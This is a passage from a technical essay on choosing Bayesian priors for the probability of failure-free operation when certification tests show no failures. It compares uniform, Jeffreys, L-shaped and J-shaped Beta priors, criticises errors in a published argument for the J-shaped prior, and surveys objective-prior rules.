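# Choosing a prior for the probability of failure-free operation in certification testing

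## Certifying a product after tests without a failure

Certification testing puts a product, such as a drug, a material specimen or a piece of software, through a series of trials before release, and the product is approved if it passes. Safety-critical equipment usually has to complete the trials without failure, and it goes back for repair after a single one. If no failures occur, an assessor still has to decide how much confidence that result justifies. A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes their beliefs about the product before testing, and updates it using the test results. When those results contain no failures, the prior can affect the assessor's conclusion more than the tests do.

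*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a real case in which a utility wanted to show its regulator that the software protecting a nuclear reactor would fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 shutdown demands. The plan was to test the system on 5,000 simulated demands, and it had to handle every one.

Suppose a product passes 1,000 tests without a failure and then faces 10,000 trials in service. How likely is it to complete them all without a failure?

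Products with very different failure rates can pass every test, so an observed failure rate of zero doesn't show that a product will never fail. A product that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests, but then only a 37% chance of completing its service life without a failure. One that fails once in 1,000 trials still has a 37% chance of passing the tests, and its chance of completing the service life is about 1 in 22,000. A product that cannot fail also passes. The probability that a product that passed will complete its service life therefore depends on how probable each of these products was before testing. Priors that statisticians have seriously proposed give values from about 0.09 to 0.999.

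### The trial model

The standard model treats each trial as a success or a failure, with the same success probability p in every trial. Given p, the trials are independent. Statisticians call these Bernoulli trials, and the chance of n successes in a row is p^n. Safety engineers call the failure probability, q = 1 - p, the probability of failure on demand (pfd).

Littlewood and Wright call independence an idealisation, but a reasonable one for the reactor, because demands are far apart in time and the system starts afresh after each shutdown. Salako and Zhao (2022) accept this justification in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, but warn that ignoring even slight dependence between tests can lead to badly misplaced confidence.

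Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, argues that software can have a failure probability, even though a program that fails on some input will fail on it every time, because it is uncertain when such an input will next arrive. On this view, p depends on both the product and its environment, so the same program can have a different p at another site.

The model can also be derived without assuming that p is a physical property. Singpurwalla and Lai (2020), in *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation*, start from exchangeability, the judgement that the order of the results is irrelevant. For example, 999 successes and one failure are equally probable whether the failure comes first, last or in the middle. Bruno de Finetti's theorem shows that anyone who judges an endless sequence of trials this way must reason as if the trials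 were independent with some fixed, unknown p, and must hold a probability distribution over p. Here p is the long-run fraction of successes. For someone who does not know p, the trials are not independent, because each success makes the next one more probable.

Bayes's rule turns the prior into a posterior, the distribution for p after the tests. It multiplies the prior density at each value of p by p^n, the probability of passing all n tests, and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. After 1,000 successes the multiplier is 0.00004 at p = 0.99, 0.37 at p = 0.999, 0.90 at p = 0.9999 and 1 at p = 1. The tests therefore nearly rule out p = 0.99 but barely change the odds between p = 0.9999 and p = 1. Yet a product with p = 0.9999 has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 trials in service, while one with p = 1 is certain to survive.

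### Beta priors and their shapes

Most published calculations take the prior from the Beta family. Beta(a, b) has density proportional to

p^(a-1) (1-p)^(b-1),

with a and b both positive. Its mean is a/(a+b), and the larger a+b is, the more tightly the distribution gathers around that mean. *Bayesian Statistics* (2024), a review for reliability engineers, gives the example of Beta(2, 3) and Beta(20, 30), which share a mean of 0.4 although the variance drops from 0.04 to under 0.005.

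The beta family is convenient because it is easy to update. Multiplying the density by p^n raises the exponent of p by n, so after n successes Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a+n, b). (Each failure would add 1 to b.) After a thousand successes, any modest initial choice of a makes little difference: starting from 1/2 or 1, the assessor ends with 1,000.5 or 1,001. But successes never change b, which governs the density near p = 1, where the reliable products are.

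| Prior | Parameters | Density at p = 0 | Density at p = 1 | Prior probability that p > 0.999 | After 1,000 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Beta(1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | Beta(1001, 1) |
| U-shaped (Jeffreys) | Beta(1/2, 1/2) | unbounded | unbounded | 0.02 | Beta(1000.5, 1/2) |
| L-shaped | Beta(a, 1), a < 1 | unbounded | a | 0.0005 for a = 1/2 | Beta(1000+a, 1) |
| J-shaped | Beta(1, b), b < 1 | b | unbounded | 0.5 for b = 0.1 | Beta(1001, b) |

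Before any tests, the uniform prior gives only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the product's probability of failure-free operation exceeds 0.999, so it is less neutral than it looks. The J-shaped prior with b = 0.1, which Singpurwalla and Lai use as their illustration, gives an even chance.

Engineers often plot the failure probability q instead of p, which mirrors the curve. If p has a Beta(a, b) prior, q has a Beta(b, a) prior, so a prior that is J-shaped for p is L-shaped for q. The uniform and Jeffreys priors are symmetric, so they look the same in both plots. Littlewood and Wright, however, write p for the failure probability, so each success increases the second parameter in their formulas.

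### Four claims about the same product

A clean record can support four different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

- The next trial will succeed. The probability of this is the mean of the posterior, (a+n)/(a+b+n).
- The next N trials will all succeed. The probability of this is the average of p^N over the posterior.
- The success probability p exceeds some threshold, such as 0.999. Engineers usually state this as confidence in an upper bound on q.
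- The product will never fail, which means that p = 1.

With the uniform prior and 1,000 successes, the next trial succeeds with probability 0.999. The probability that p exceeds 0.999 is 0.63, and the probability that it exceeds 0.997 is 0.95. The next 10,000 trials all succeed with probability 0.09, and the probability that the product never fails is zero.

Multiplying the single-trial figure by itself 10,000 times gives about 0.00005, which is too low for the 10,000-trial figure because it ignores the evidence each further success would add. Littlewood's benchmark for such predictions, based on a simple Bayesian argument, is that a system that has run for some period without failure has a 50:50 chance of running as long again. The uniform prior gives nearly the same answer here, 1,001/2,001 for another 1,000 trials.

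Safety requirements often specify a level of confidence that q is below a threshold, but Littlewood and Wright think this addresses the wrong question. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that q is below 0.001. (The classical confidence bound, which uses no prior, needs 4,603.) Under the same posterior, the probability of no failure is 99% over the next 46 demands, 90% over the next 500 and 82% over the next 1,000. They worry that people will read "99% confident" as "practically certain" and treat q as if it were 0.001.

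That shortcut, which puts the chance of surviving 1,000 demands at 37%, is pessimistic under the uniform prior. But the bound alone doesn't guarantee this. It leaves a 1% chance that q exceeds 0.001. If all of that 1% were at q = 1, meaning the product always fails, the probability of failure on the next demand could be as high as 0.011, eleven times the bound.

A cautious assessor therefore has to decide which claim to make before choosing the prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the prior that is most pessimistic about a bound on q differs from the one that is most pessimistic about future operation without failure. They also consider a looser claim, that the product will fail no more than a stated number of times, which suits applications that can tolerate an occasional failure.

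People usually base the claim that a product never fails on something other than testing. For software, the natural argument is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Littlewood notes that proofs can contain errors and that a specification can miss what the engineers needed. An assessor might still give the claim some positive probability, but no Beta prior can express that.

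### Point masses and high densities

A point mass is a positive probability placed on a single value. An assessor might give 10% to p = 1 exactly and spread the other 90% over lower values. A density must be multiplied by the width of an interval to give a probability, and a single point has no width, so its probability under a density is zero.

Singpurwalla and Lai confuse density with probability. They describe the L-shaped prior as having a "probability mass" at p = 1, where it has a finite density a, and they say that testing raises the probability there from a to a+n. With a = 1/2 and 1,000 successes, this "probability" would be 1,000.5. The posterior gives a probability of about 0.001 that p lies within one millionth of 1. The probability is proportionally smaller for narrower intervals and zero at p = 1 itself.

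A prior whose density is unbounded at p = 1 still gives zero probability to p = 1 itself. The J-shaped prior with b = 0.1 puts 25% of its probability within a millionth of p = 1 and 6% within a trillionth, and this share falls slowly to zero as the interval narrows. For a service life of 10,000 trials, the difference from a true point mass may be slight, since a product that fails once in a trillion trials will almost certainly not fail in that time.

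The difference matters most when N is large. For any p below 1, p^N tends to zero as N grows, so the probability of N further successes falls towards the posterior probability that p is exactly 1. Under every Beta prior that probability is zero, however many tests the product has passed. This includes the J-shaped prior, although Singpurwalla and Lai conclude that the forecast under it tends to one.

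### Conditions on the tests

These calculations are of little use unless the tests resemble conditions in service. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for the European Space Agency, Strigini and Littlewood (1997) define statistical testing as testing with randomly generated cases that have the same probabilities as in actual use. For the reactor, the engineers listed types of emergency, such as a pipe break with loss of coolant. They selected a type at random and then its details, such as the size and location of the break.

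Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the distribution of inputs in testing and in service must be identical, not just very similar. Some software has a maintenance mode, triggered by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops performing its critical function. The past record will usually not contain that combination. If a new application occasionally produces it, the software will occasionally fail, even if every other input matches the record perfectly. The software's surroundings also matter. Ladkin and Littlewood report a case in which developers assured the assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. Taken literally, the condition is very hard to meet, and they doubt that anyone could demonstrate it for an operating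 system with some 100 million logged hours.

The testers must also notice every failure. If their checks miss half of the failures, 1,000 tests with no observed failure provide only about as much evidence as 500 tests in which every failure would be noticed.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) disputes the assumption that p is constant. It imagines a program with a 16-bit counter that works 65,535 times and fails on the next run, and another that mishandles 29 February and so runs for 35,040 hours before it fails. In the running example, a 12-bit counter would cause the same kind of failure by overflowing on the 4,096th use, well after the tests and well within the service life. Littlewood's point about inputs arriving at random doesn't answer this objection, because these faults depend on elapsed use or on the date. Restarting the product before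 every trial, both in testing and in service, would prevent the counter failure but not the date failure. Even a restart may not clear all of the product's state. Ladkin and Littlewood mention that the Linux kernel deliberately leaves part of its memory unchanged on restart to supply a seed for random numbers.

Finally, the product must not change. Daniels and Tudor hold that a result applies only to the version tested, on the same hardware, and that any modification restarts the count unless someone can justify keeping the earlier data. Littlewood likewise recommends treating a repaired program as a new one, because there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do. But restarting the count can be too lenient, because it also discards the evidence that the earlier version failed. With the uniform prior and the reactor's 99% requirement, Littlewood and Wright calculate that a failure on the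 1,000th demand should raise the number of failure-free demands required next from 4,602 to 5,635. In the running example, the 1,000 successes therefore all come from one unchanged version, and no failures of an earlier version have been left out.

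## Calculation: what uniform, Jeffreys, L-shaped and J-shaped priors predict

After n successes, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a+n, b) posterior, from which every forecast can be calculated. In the running example, the four standard prior shapes give almost identical forecasts for the next trial, but their forecasts for the next 10,000 trials differ by a factor of nearly nine.

### The next trial

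The chance that the next trial succeeds is the posterior mean,

(a+n)/(a+b+n).

After 1,000 successes, the predicted probability that the next trial succeeds is 0.9990 for the uniform prior and the L-shaped Beta(1/2, 1), 0.9995 for Jeffreys and 0.9999 for the J-shaped Beta(1, 0.1). An assessor who looked only at these figures could reasonably conclude that the choice of prior doesn't matter much.

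The differences are easier to see in the chance of failure, b/(a+b+n), which is close to b/n. It is about 1 in 1,000 for the uniform and L-shaped priors, 1 in 2,000 for Jeffreys and 1 in 10,000 for the J-shaped prior. In a published comment on *Natural Induction* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2009), the statistician Dennis Lindley pointed out that the Jeffreys forecast, (n+1/2)/(n+1) = (2n+1)/(2n+2), is what the uniform prior would give after twice as many successes.

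### A run of successes

To find the chance of N successes in a row, multiply the next-trial chances together, updating after each success:

(a+n)/(a+b+n) × (a+n+1)/(a+b+n+1) × ... × (a+n+N-1)/(a+b+n+N-1).

With the uniform prior, the product begins 1,001/1,002 × 1,002/1,003 × 1,003/1,004. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, leaving the first numerator over the last denominator, so the forecast for 10,000 trials is 1,001/11,001, or 0.091. The same cancellation works whenever b = 1 and leaves (a+n)/(a+n+N). The L-shaped prior therefore gives 1,000.5/11,000.5, which is also 0.091.

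For other values of b the terms don't cancel so neatly. The gamma function, written Γ, extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole, and it satisfies Γ(x+1) = xΓ(x). This property collapses the product to

Γ(a+n+N) Γ(a+b+n) / [Γ(a+b+n+N) Γ(a+n)].

Averaging p^N over the posterior gives the same expression.

The formula is exact but hard to read. A much simpler one comes from an old result on ratios of gamma functions, which Tricomi and Erdelyi, in *The Asymptotic Expansion of a Ratio of Gamma Functions*, obtain from Stirling's series: for large z, Γ(z+b)/Γ(z) is close to z^b. Applying it once at z = a+n and once at z = a+n+N, and dropping a because it is small beside n, gives

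(n/(n+N))^b.

In the running example, n/(n+N) is 1/11, so the approximate forecasts are 1/11 for b = 1, the square root of 1/11 for b = 1/2, and the tenth root of 1/11 for b = 0.1. All are within 0.0001 of the exact values.

| Further trials, N | Uniform | L-shaped Beta(1/2, 1) | Jeffreys | J-shaped Beta(1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9990 | 0.9990 | 0.9995 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
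| 10,000 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 100,000 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 1 million | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.032 | 0.50 |
| 1 billion | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.0010 | 0.25 |

Berger and colleagues derive the uniform and Jeffreys results for a finite batch, such as a production run in which an inspector tests some items and asks whether the whole run conforms. If N counts the whole batch, including the items already tested, the uniform prior gives (n+1)/(N+1) and the Jeffreys prior gives roughly the square root of n/N. For a batch of 11,000 items with 1,000 tested, these formulas give the same 0.091 and 0.30 as above, so the forecasts don't depend on assuming an endless sequence of trials. Lindley found the difference between the two results surprising because the Jeffreys prior looks so close to the uniform, and he attributed it to the extra probability that the Jeffreys prior gives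 to values near 1.

### What a and b do

The approximation doesn't contain a, and even an extreme value of a has little effect on the forecast. Under a Beta(0.01, 0.1) prior, the first trial has only a 9% chance of success, because most of the prior probability is on products that almost always fail. After 1,000 successes, that prior gives a forecast of 0.79 for the next 10,000 trials, the same as the J-shaped Beta(1, 0.1). The forecasts match because the first few successes rule out the products that almost always fail, and the two priors have the same shape over the rest.

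A large a changes the forecast because a works like a count of earlier successes. With b = 1, a must be 9,000 to raise the 10,000-trial forecast to one half, which amounts to crediting the product with about 9,000 successes that nobody observed.

Under the J-shaped prior Beta(1, b), the probability that the failure probability q is below some small value x is x^b. If an assessor already knows that a product fails less than once in 1,000 trials, then b = 0.1 implies a 79% chance that it also fails less than once in 10,000, a 63% chance that it fails less than once in 100,000, and a 50% chance that it fails less than once in a million. The chance of being under one in a million is 1 in 1,000 with the uniform prior and about 1 in 32 with Jeffreys. Someone who proposes b = 0.1 for a real product therefore has to be willing to defend the belief that half of all products better than one in a thousand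 are also better than one in a million.

Under the J-shaped prior, Beta(1, 0.1), much of the forecast probability is there before any testing. An untested product has a 38% chance of completing 10,000 trials without failure, and after 1,000 successes the chance of completing the next 10,000 is 79%. The same tests raise the probability from 1 in 10,001 to 9% under the uniform prior, and from 0.6% to 30% under the Jeffreys prior.

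The value of b also explains why all these forecasts eventually fall towards zero. After m successes, the chance of failing on the next trial is about b/m. This chance shrinks as successes accumulate, but the total risk keeps growing because the sum of 1/m has no upper limit. Between trial n and trial n+N, the risks add up to about b times the logarithm of (n+N)/n, which again gives (n/(n+N))^b as the chance of no failure. Once N is much larger than n, each tenfold increase in N divides the uniform forecast by 10 and the Jeffreys forecast by about 3.2, and reduces the J-shaped forecast by about a fifth.

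### How far ahead the forecast stays above one half

Setting (n/(n+N))^b equal to 1/2 and solving for N gives the number of further trials that the product has an even chance of completing:

N = n(2^(1/b) - 1).

After n successes, the horizon is about n trials for the uniform and L-shaped priors, 3n for the Jeffreys prior and 1,023n for the J-shaped prior with b = 0.1. With 1,000 successes, these horizons are about 1,000, 3,000 and 1,023,000 trials.

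The half-chance horizon is a better summary than the average number of further successes. For a record without failures, Littlewood and Wright's formula for that average gives (a+n)/(b-1), which holds only when b is greater than 1. For all four priors here the average is infinite, because each leaves a small probability of extremely long runs. This is true even of the uniform prior, under which the product has a 91% chance of failing within 10,000 trials.

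An even chance of no failure is a low standard for safety-critical equipment. Replacing 1/2 by a general target f gives N = n(f^(-1/b) - 1). For a 90% chance of no failure, 1,000 successes support 111 further trials under the uniform prior, 235 under Jeffreys and about 1,870 under the J-shape. For a 99% chance, the figures are 10, 20 and 106. The J-shaped prior therefore supports about a million further trials at an even chance, but only about a tenth as many as the product has already passed at a 99% chance.

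The horizon is also very sensitive to b when b is small. Halving b from 0.1 to 0.05 moves the half-chance horizon from about a million trials to about a billion. The tests provide little evidence for choosing between these two values, because a product drawn from the Beta(1, 0.1) prior has a 48% chance of passing 1,000 tests and one drawn from Beta(1, 0.05) has a 69% chance. A clean record therefore favours the smaller b by a factor of less than 1.5.

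### Littlewood and Strigini's 50:50 result

The uniform prior's horizon of n is the discrete version of Littlewood's 50:50 benchmark for systems that run continuously. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate per hour. They give that rate a gamma prior, which plays the same role for rates as the Beta prior does for probabilities. After t0 hours without failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

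((c+t0)/(c+t0+t))^b.

The letters here match the Beta case, whereas Littlewood and Strigini use a for the exponent and b for the hours. The constant c acts like extra hours of failure-free running, just as a acts like extra successes in the Beta case. The exponent b again describes how the prior behaves near perfect reliability.

If every failure rate has equal prior density, then b = 1 and c = 0, and the chance is t0/(t0+t). At t = t0 this is one half.

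This makes some common requirements impossible to check by testing. Littlewood and Strigini cite the requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. An assessor who starts from the flat prior and wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion failure-free hours, which takes more than 100,000 years on a single machine. Littlewood and Wright (1996), in *Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from other Products*, call the 50:50 result a "weak conclusion", even though it comes from a test with no failures, the best possible outcome.

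The flat prior is arguably arbitrary, and Littlewood and Strigini concede that it is rather unrealistic. They first considered expressing ignorance by letting b and c both shrink towards zero, so that the posterior depends only on the data. This works reasonably well when some failures have been recorded, but with none the posterior does not integrate to a finite total and so yields no forecast. In the Beta calculation, as b shrinks towards zero, the predicted probability of no failures in any fixed number of further trials rises towards 1, even after a single success.

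Littlewood and Strigini then ask what an assessor would have to believe beforehand for a short test to justify a strong claim. In their example, the software has run for 1,000 hours, and the requirement is an even chance of lasting a million. To meet it, b must be greater than 0.1003, with c chosen to match. With b = 0.11 and c = 837.2, the prior gives the software a 46% chance of running for a million hours without failure before any testing. With b = 0.5 and c = 332,333, the chance is 49.9%. They conclude that the assessor must believe in the million-hour system at the outset, and that the test contributes almost nothing.

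The two examples slightly overstate the point. With c = 1 and b just above 0.1003, the initial chance is 25%, and the 1,000 hours double it to 50%. The J-shaped prior Beta(1, 0.1) gives almost the same result. An untested product has a 24% chance of a million successes, and 1,000 successful tests raise this to 50%. The test can therefore raise the chance substantially under such a prior, but the assessor must still believe, before any testing, that about one product in four would last a million trials.

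To see what could justify such a belief, Littlewood and Strigini look first at the record of the development method. Suppose a method has been used n times and has delivered an ultra-reliable product every time. Applying the uniform prior's next-trial formula to whole projects, the chance that it succeeds again is (n+1)/(n+2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next product falls short. They consider even this optimistic, because projects differ and few methods have a documented record of success at this level. Dividing the system into parts and combining their reliabilities doesn't help much with design faults, since the model for combining them usually comes from the same design that may contain the fault. Combining a good process record with a long failure-free test gives a better answer than the test alone, but they judge that the improvement is not dramatic.

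They also say that quibbles over how to represent ignorance cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude. The horizons above support this for the usual ignorance priors, since moving from the uniform to the Jeffreys prior only triples the horizon. The J-shaped prior with b = 0.1 multiplies it by about a thousand, but only because it encodes a strong assumption about how many products are extremely reliable, so nobody could fairly call it a representation of ignorance.

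### Singpurwalla and Lai's argument for the J-shape

Singpurwalla and Lai make the opposite complaint. They ask when testing alone can certify a product or establish a law of nature, and they think experimenters who have seen a long run of successes would object to a forecast near zero. They therefore judge each prior largely by whether its forecast approaches 1. They also insist that the prior be an honest opinion, and deny wanting people to manipulate priors to get a product certified.

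Of the Beta priors, they consider the U-shaped, L-shaped and J-shaped ones the most relevant. At first they call the L-shape the most promising, because they mistake its finite density at p = 1 for a positive probability that the product never fails. They then correctly derive its forecast, (a+n)/(a+n+N), see that it falls to zero as N grows, and reject the L-shape as unsuitable. They should have recognized from this limit that the finite density was not a point mass.

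They list the U-shape as a candidate but never calculate its forecast, so the Jeffreys value of 0.30 doesn't appear in their comparison.

For the J-shaped prior, Singpurwalla and Lai give the right ratio of gamma functions, though they say the forecast is proportional to this ratio when it is equal to it. In their appendix they expand the ratio into a product of N terms and conclude that the product tends to 1 as N grows, because each term is close to 1 when n is large. This is wrong because N is also the number of terms, so the product shrinks as N grows. With n = 1,000 and b = 0.1, the first term is 1,001/1,001.1, or 0.9999, and each later term is slightly closer to 1. Yet the product of 10,000 terms is 0.79. For a million terms it is 0.50, and for a trillion it is 0.13.

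In the main text they say, slightly differently, that as N grows the limit is zero for small or moderate n but approaches 1 when n is large. This is also wrong, since the limit is zero for every n. The forecast does tend to 1 if n grows while N stays fixed, which is the case their graph shows, with N at 10,000. At b = 0.1 the forecast is 0.63 after 100 successes, 0.79 after 1,000, 0.93 after 10,000 and 0.99 after 100,000.

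The uniform prior and the L-shape that they rejected also pass that test. The uniform prior's forecast for 10,000 trials is 0.50 after 10,000 successes, 0.91 after 100,000 and 0.99 after a million. They evaluated the L-shape with N growing but the J-shape, in effect, with n growing, and the contrast between the two priors comes largely from this difference. If n and N grow together, the forecast approaches a value that depends only on their ratio. The J-shaped forecast is 0.79 both for a product that passes 1,000 tests and then faces 10,000 trials and for one that passes a million tests and then faces ten million.

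A J-shaped prior still slows the decline. Its forecasts are higher than those of the uniform prior at every horizon, and over 10,000 trials the difference, 0.79 against 0.09, could easily decide whether a product is approved. However, "J-shaped" covers every b below 1, and Singpurwalla and Lai offer no argument for 0.1 in particular. With b = 0.5 the 10,000-trial forecast is 0.30, with b = 0.2 it is 0.62, and with b = 0.05 it is 0.89. An assessor could get 0.99 by choosing b = 0.0042, but this prior already gives an untested product a 96% chance of completing the 10,000 trials. The value of b is also the obvious place for an opponent to begin challenging a favourable prior, a risk that Singpurwalla and Lai themselves raise for cases where the parties are adversaries.

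### Cutting off the low values of p

A product usually reaches certification after a good deal of debugging, so an assessor may be sure that p is not, say, 0.3. Singpurwalla and Lai therefore propose a J-shaped prior that gives no probability to values below some cut-off w. They prefer it to the ordinary J-shaped prior because its forecast approaches 1 faster.

The idea is sensible, but they update the prior incorrectly. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior density by p^n wherever the prior begins, but their posterior contains (p-w)^n, which is zero at p = w. With w = 0.999, a single success would rule out a product that succeeds 999 times in 1,000.

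For products close to perfection, the error in effect multiplies the number of tests by 1/(1-w). With w = 0.9, the paper's posterior treats 1,000 successes roughly as if they were 10,000, and the 10,000-trial forecast for b = 0.1 rises from 0.79 to 0.93. The error therefore overstates reliability, which is dangerous in a safety calculation. The printed forecast formula also divides the ordinary J-shaped forecast by (1-w)^(n+b), which can push a probability above 1. In the running example, it gives 2.1 even with a cut-off as low as w = 0.001.

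With a cut-off at w, the correct forecast is the ordinary one multiplied by a ratio. The numerator is the probability, under the ordinary prior, that p exceeds w after n+N successes, and the denominator is the same probability after n successes. If the tests have already ruled out values below w, both probabilities are nearly 1 and the cut-off has almost no effect. The table gives the chance of completing 10,000 trials after 1,000 successes.

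| Prior | No cut-off | w = 0.99 | w = 0.999 | w = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Jeffreys | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| J-shaped, b = 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

A cut-off at 0.99 has no visible effect, because a product that fails once in 100 trials almost never passes 1,000 tests. Any fixed cut-off w below 1 likewise has no visible effect once n is large enough. A cut-off at 0.9999 has a large effect, especially for the uniform prior. But it excludes products such as one that fails once in 2,000 trials, which has a 61% chance of passing the tests, so the assessor would need strong evidence from elsewhere to rule it out. The cut-off also leaves the shape of the prior near p = 1 unchanged, so the forecast still falls to zero as N grows.

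Singpurwalla and Lai also examine a prior whose density is unbounded at w and finite at p = 1. They reject it, partly because they conclude that even many successes barely change the density at p = 1, but this density actually rises to about n after n successes. When w = 0, this prior is the L-shape, and they had already correctly found that the L-shape's density at p = 1 rises from a to a+n.

They admit that nobody can easily name a precise value for w, and suggest averaging over a distribution for it. They choose the posterior for w directly instead of updating this distribution by Bayes's rule, because they have no probability model linking the test results to w. The posterior's parameters come from a table that they describe as only one possibility. With these parameters, w may lie anywhere between 0 and 1 after one success, but must lie between 0.95 and 1 after 1,000.

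Under their own prior, the chance of passing n tests for a given cut-off w is the average of p^n over the prior that starts at w. With b = 0.1 and 1,000 tests, this is 0.48 for w = 0 and 0.76 for w = 0.99, so passing the tests is only mild evidence for the higher cut-off. If w starts out uniform between 0 and 1, passing raises the probability that w exceeds 0.95 from 5% to about 7% by Bayes's rule, whereas in their table it rises to 100%. The jump to 100% would have done little harm to the forecast if the posterior had included p^n, since most of the range they allow for w lies below 0.99, where the cut-off leaves the forecast at 0.79.

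## Arguments from principle for and against the default priors

If testing produces no failures, the forecast for a long service life depends almost entirely on b, the parameter that sets the shape of the prior near p = 1. Statisticians have general rules for choosing a prior when an assessor knows little about the product or prefers not to use what they know. For success-or-failure trials, the best-known rules give b = 1, b = 1/2 or b = 0.

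### Indifference and the uniform prior

The oldest rule is the principle of insufficient reason, which goes back to Laplace. Under this rule, possibilities are given equal probability if nothing favours one over another. Applying it to the values of p gives the uniform prior, with b = 1.

If all possibilities are treated as equally likely, the probability of each depends on how one divides them up. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, repeat an example about the star Sirius. If the possibilities are "life" and "no life", life gets probability 1/2. If they are "life", "planets without life" and "no planets", it gets 1/3. Kass and Wasserman don't think this is a serious problem in practice, because scientists can usually judge what level of detail is sensible.

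The choice can greatly affect a certification forecast. Suppose engineers list ten ways in which a product can fail, and an assessor puts a uniform prior on all combinations of probabilities for the eleven possible outcomes of a trial. The prior for p is then Beta(1, 10). After 1,000 successes and no failures, the probability that the next 10,000 trials all succeed is about 4 in 100 billion, compared with 0.09 under a uniform prior on p. The forecast drops because the engineers listed more ways to fail, although they learned nothing new about the product.

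The choice of scale raises the same difficulty. *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010) points out that a prior that is flat in p becomes a bell-shaped curve in the log-odds, log(p/(1-p)). The prior is also not flat across orders of magnitude of the failure probability q. It puts 90% of its probability on values of q above 0.1 and only 0.09% on values between 0.0001 and 0.001.

Thomas Bayes had a better argument, which concerns the test results and not p. As Berger, Bernardo and Sun recount in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism*, he argued that before n trials, every number of successes from 0 to n should be equally likely. With a uniform prior, the probability of k successes is

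C(n, k) ∫ p^k (1-p)^(n-k) dp = 1/(n+1),

where C(n, k) counts the orders in which the k successes can occur. The result is the same for every k. The converse also holds. If all counts are equally likely for every n, then the average of p^n is 1/(n+1) for every n, and the uniform prior is the only distribution with those averages.

Expressing p as log-odds doesn't affect this argument, because the number of successes stays the same. The argument also doesn't require an unknown p. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, considers an urn with a finite number of black and white balls, where every possible number of black balls is equally likely. After a run of black balls, the chance that the next is black is the same as under the uniform prior, as Prevost and L'Huilier found in 1799.

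But Bayes's condition is hard to accept for a product that has reached certification. It makes zero failures in 1,000 tests one of 1,001 equally likely results, no more probable than 1,000 failures. A manufacturer that pays for a test it can pass only without a failure presumably rates its chances higher than that. The Jeffreys prior raises the chance of passing only to 1.8%. According to his friend Richard Price, whom Zabell quotes, Bayes himself came to think his postulate "might not perhaps be looked upon by all as reasonable".

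### Jeffreys's rule

In 1946 Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives the same prior whichever scale one uses. The rule is based on the Fisher information, which measures how well a trial distinguishes a value of p from nearby values.

Let x be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The logarithm of the probability of the result is

x log p + (1-x) log(1-p).

Differentiating twice with respect to p and reversing the sign gives x/p² + (1-x)/(1-p)². Since x is 1 with probability p, the expected value of this is

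I(p) = 1/p + 1/(1-p) = 1/(p(1-p)).

Jeffreys's rule makes the prior density proportional to the square root of I(p), which is p^(-1/2) (1-p)^(-1/2). This is Beta(1/2, 1/2), so b = 1/2.

Two assessors who apply the rule on different scales end up with the same beliefs about the product. Suppose one uses p and the other uses a quantity φ, such as the log-odds. By the chain rule, the information about φ is I(p) multiplied by (dp/dφ)², and its square root is √I(p) multiplied by |dp/dφ|. Changing variables from p to φ multiplies a probability density by the same factor, so the two priors agree.

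On the scale φ = arcsin √p, the Fisher information is constant and the Jeffreys prior is flat. The interval from p = 0.999 to p = 1 has the same length on that scale as the interval from 0.484 to 0.516, so the prior gives each a probability of 2%.

Invariance is an advantage over the uniform prior, but it doesn't single out Jeffreys' rule, because other invariant priors exist, as Kass and Wasserman note. Jeffreys was not dogmatic about the rule. He had recommended a constant density for a quantity on a bounded interval, which for p means the uniform prior. In later work he treated such choices as conventions, like units of measurement, that scientists might settle by international agreement.

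The Jeffreys prior also depends on the test plan. Kass and Wasserman show that it differs between tossing a coin a fixed number of times and tossing until a head appears. Many statisticians object to this, because the same results then lead to different conclusions depending on what the testers would have done if the results had been different. *Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships* (2013) offers some support for letting the prior depend on the plan. It compared a fixed number of trials with trials that continue until a fixed number of failures. For each plan, posterior probabilities matched long-run frequencies much better with that plan's own Jeffreys prior than with the other's.

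Certification tests often stop at the first failure, so the point applies directly. With a planned maximum of n tests, the expected number of tests is (1-p^n)/(1-p), and the information becomes

(1-p^n) / (p(1-p)²).

For n = 1,000, the resulting prior gives a probability of 0.33 that the next 10,000 trials will be failure-free, compared with 0.30 for the ordinary Jeffreys prior. If the testers set no maximum and continue until a failure, the rule gives Beta(1/2, 0), which yields no forecast until a failure occurs.

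### The reference prior

In 1979, José Bernardo instead looked for the prior under which the assessor expects to learn the most from the data. The information gained from a particular set of results is the average, over the posterior, of log(posterior density/prior density). The expected gain is the average of this quantity over all possible results, weighted by their probabilities under the prior.

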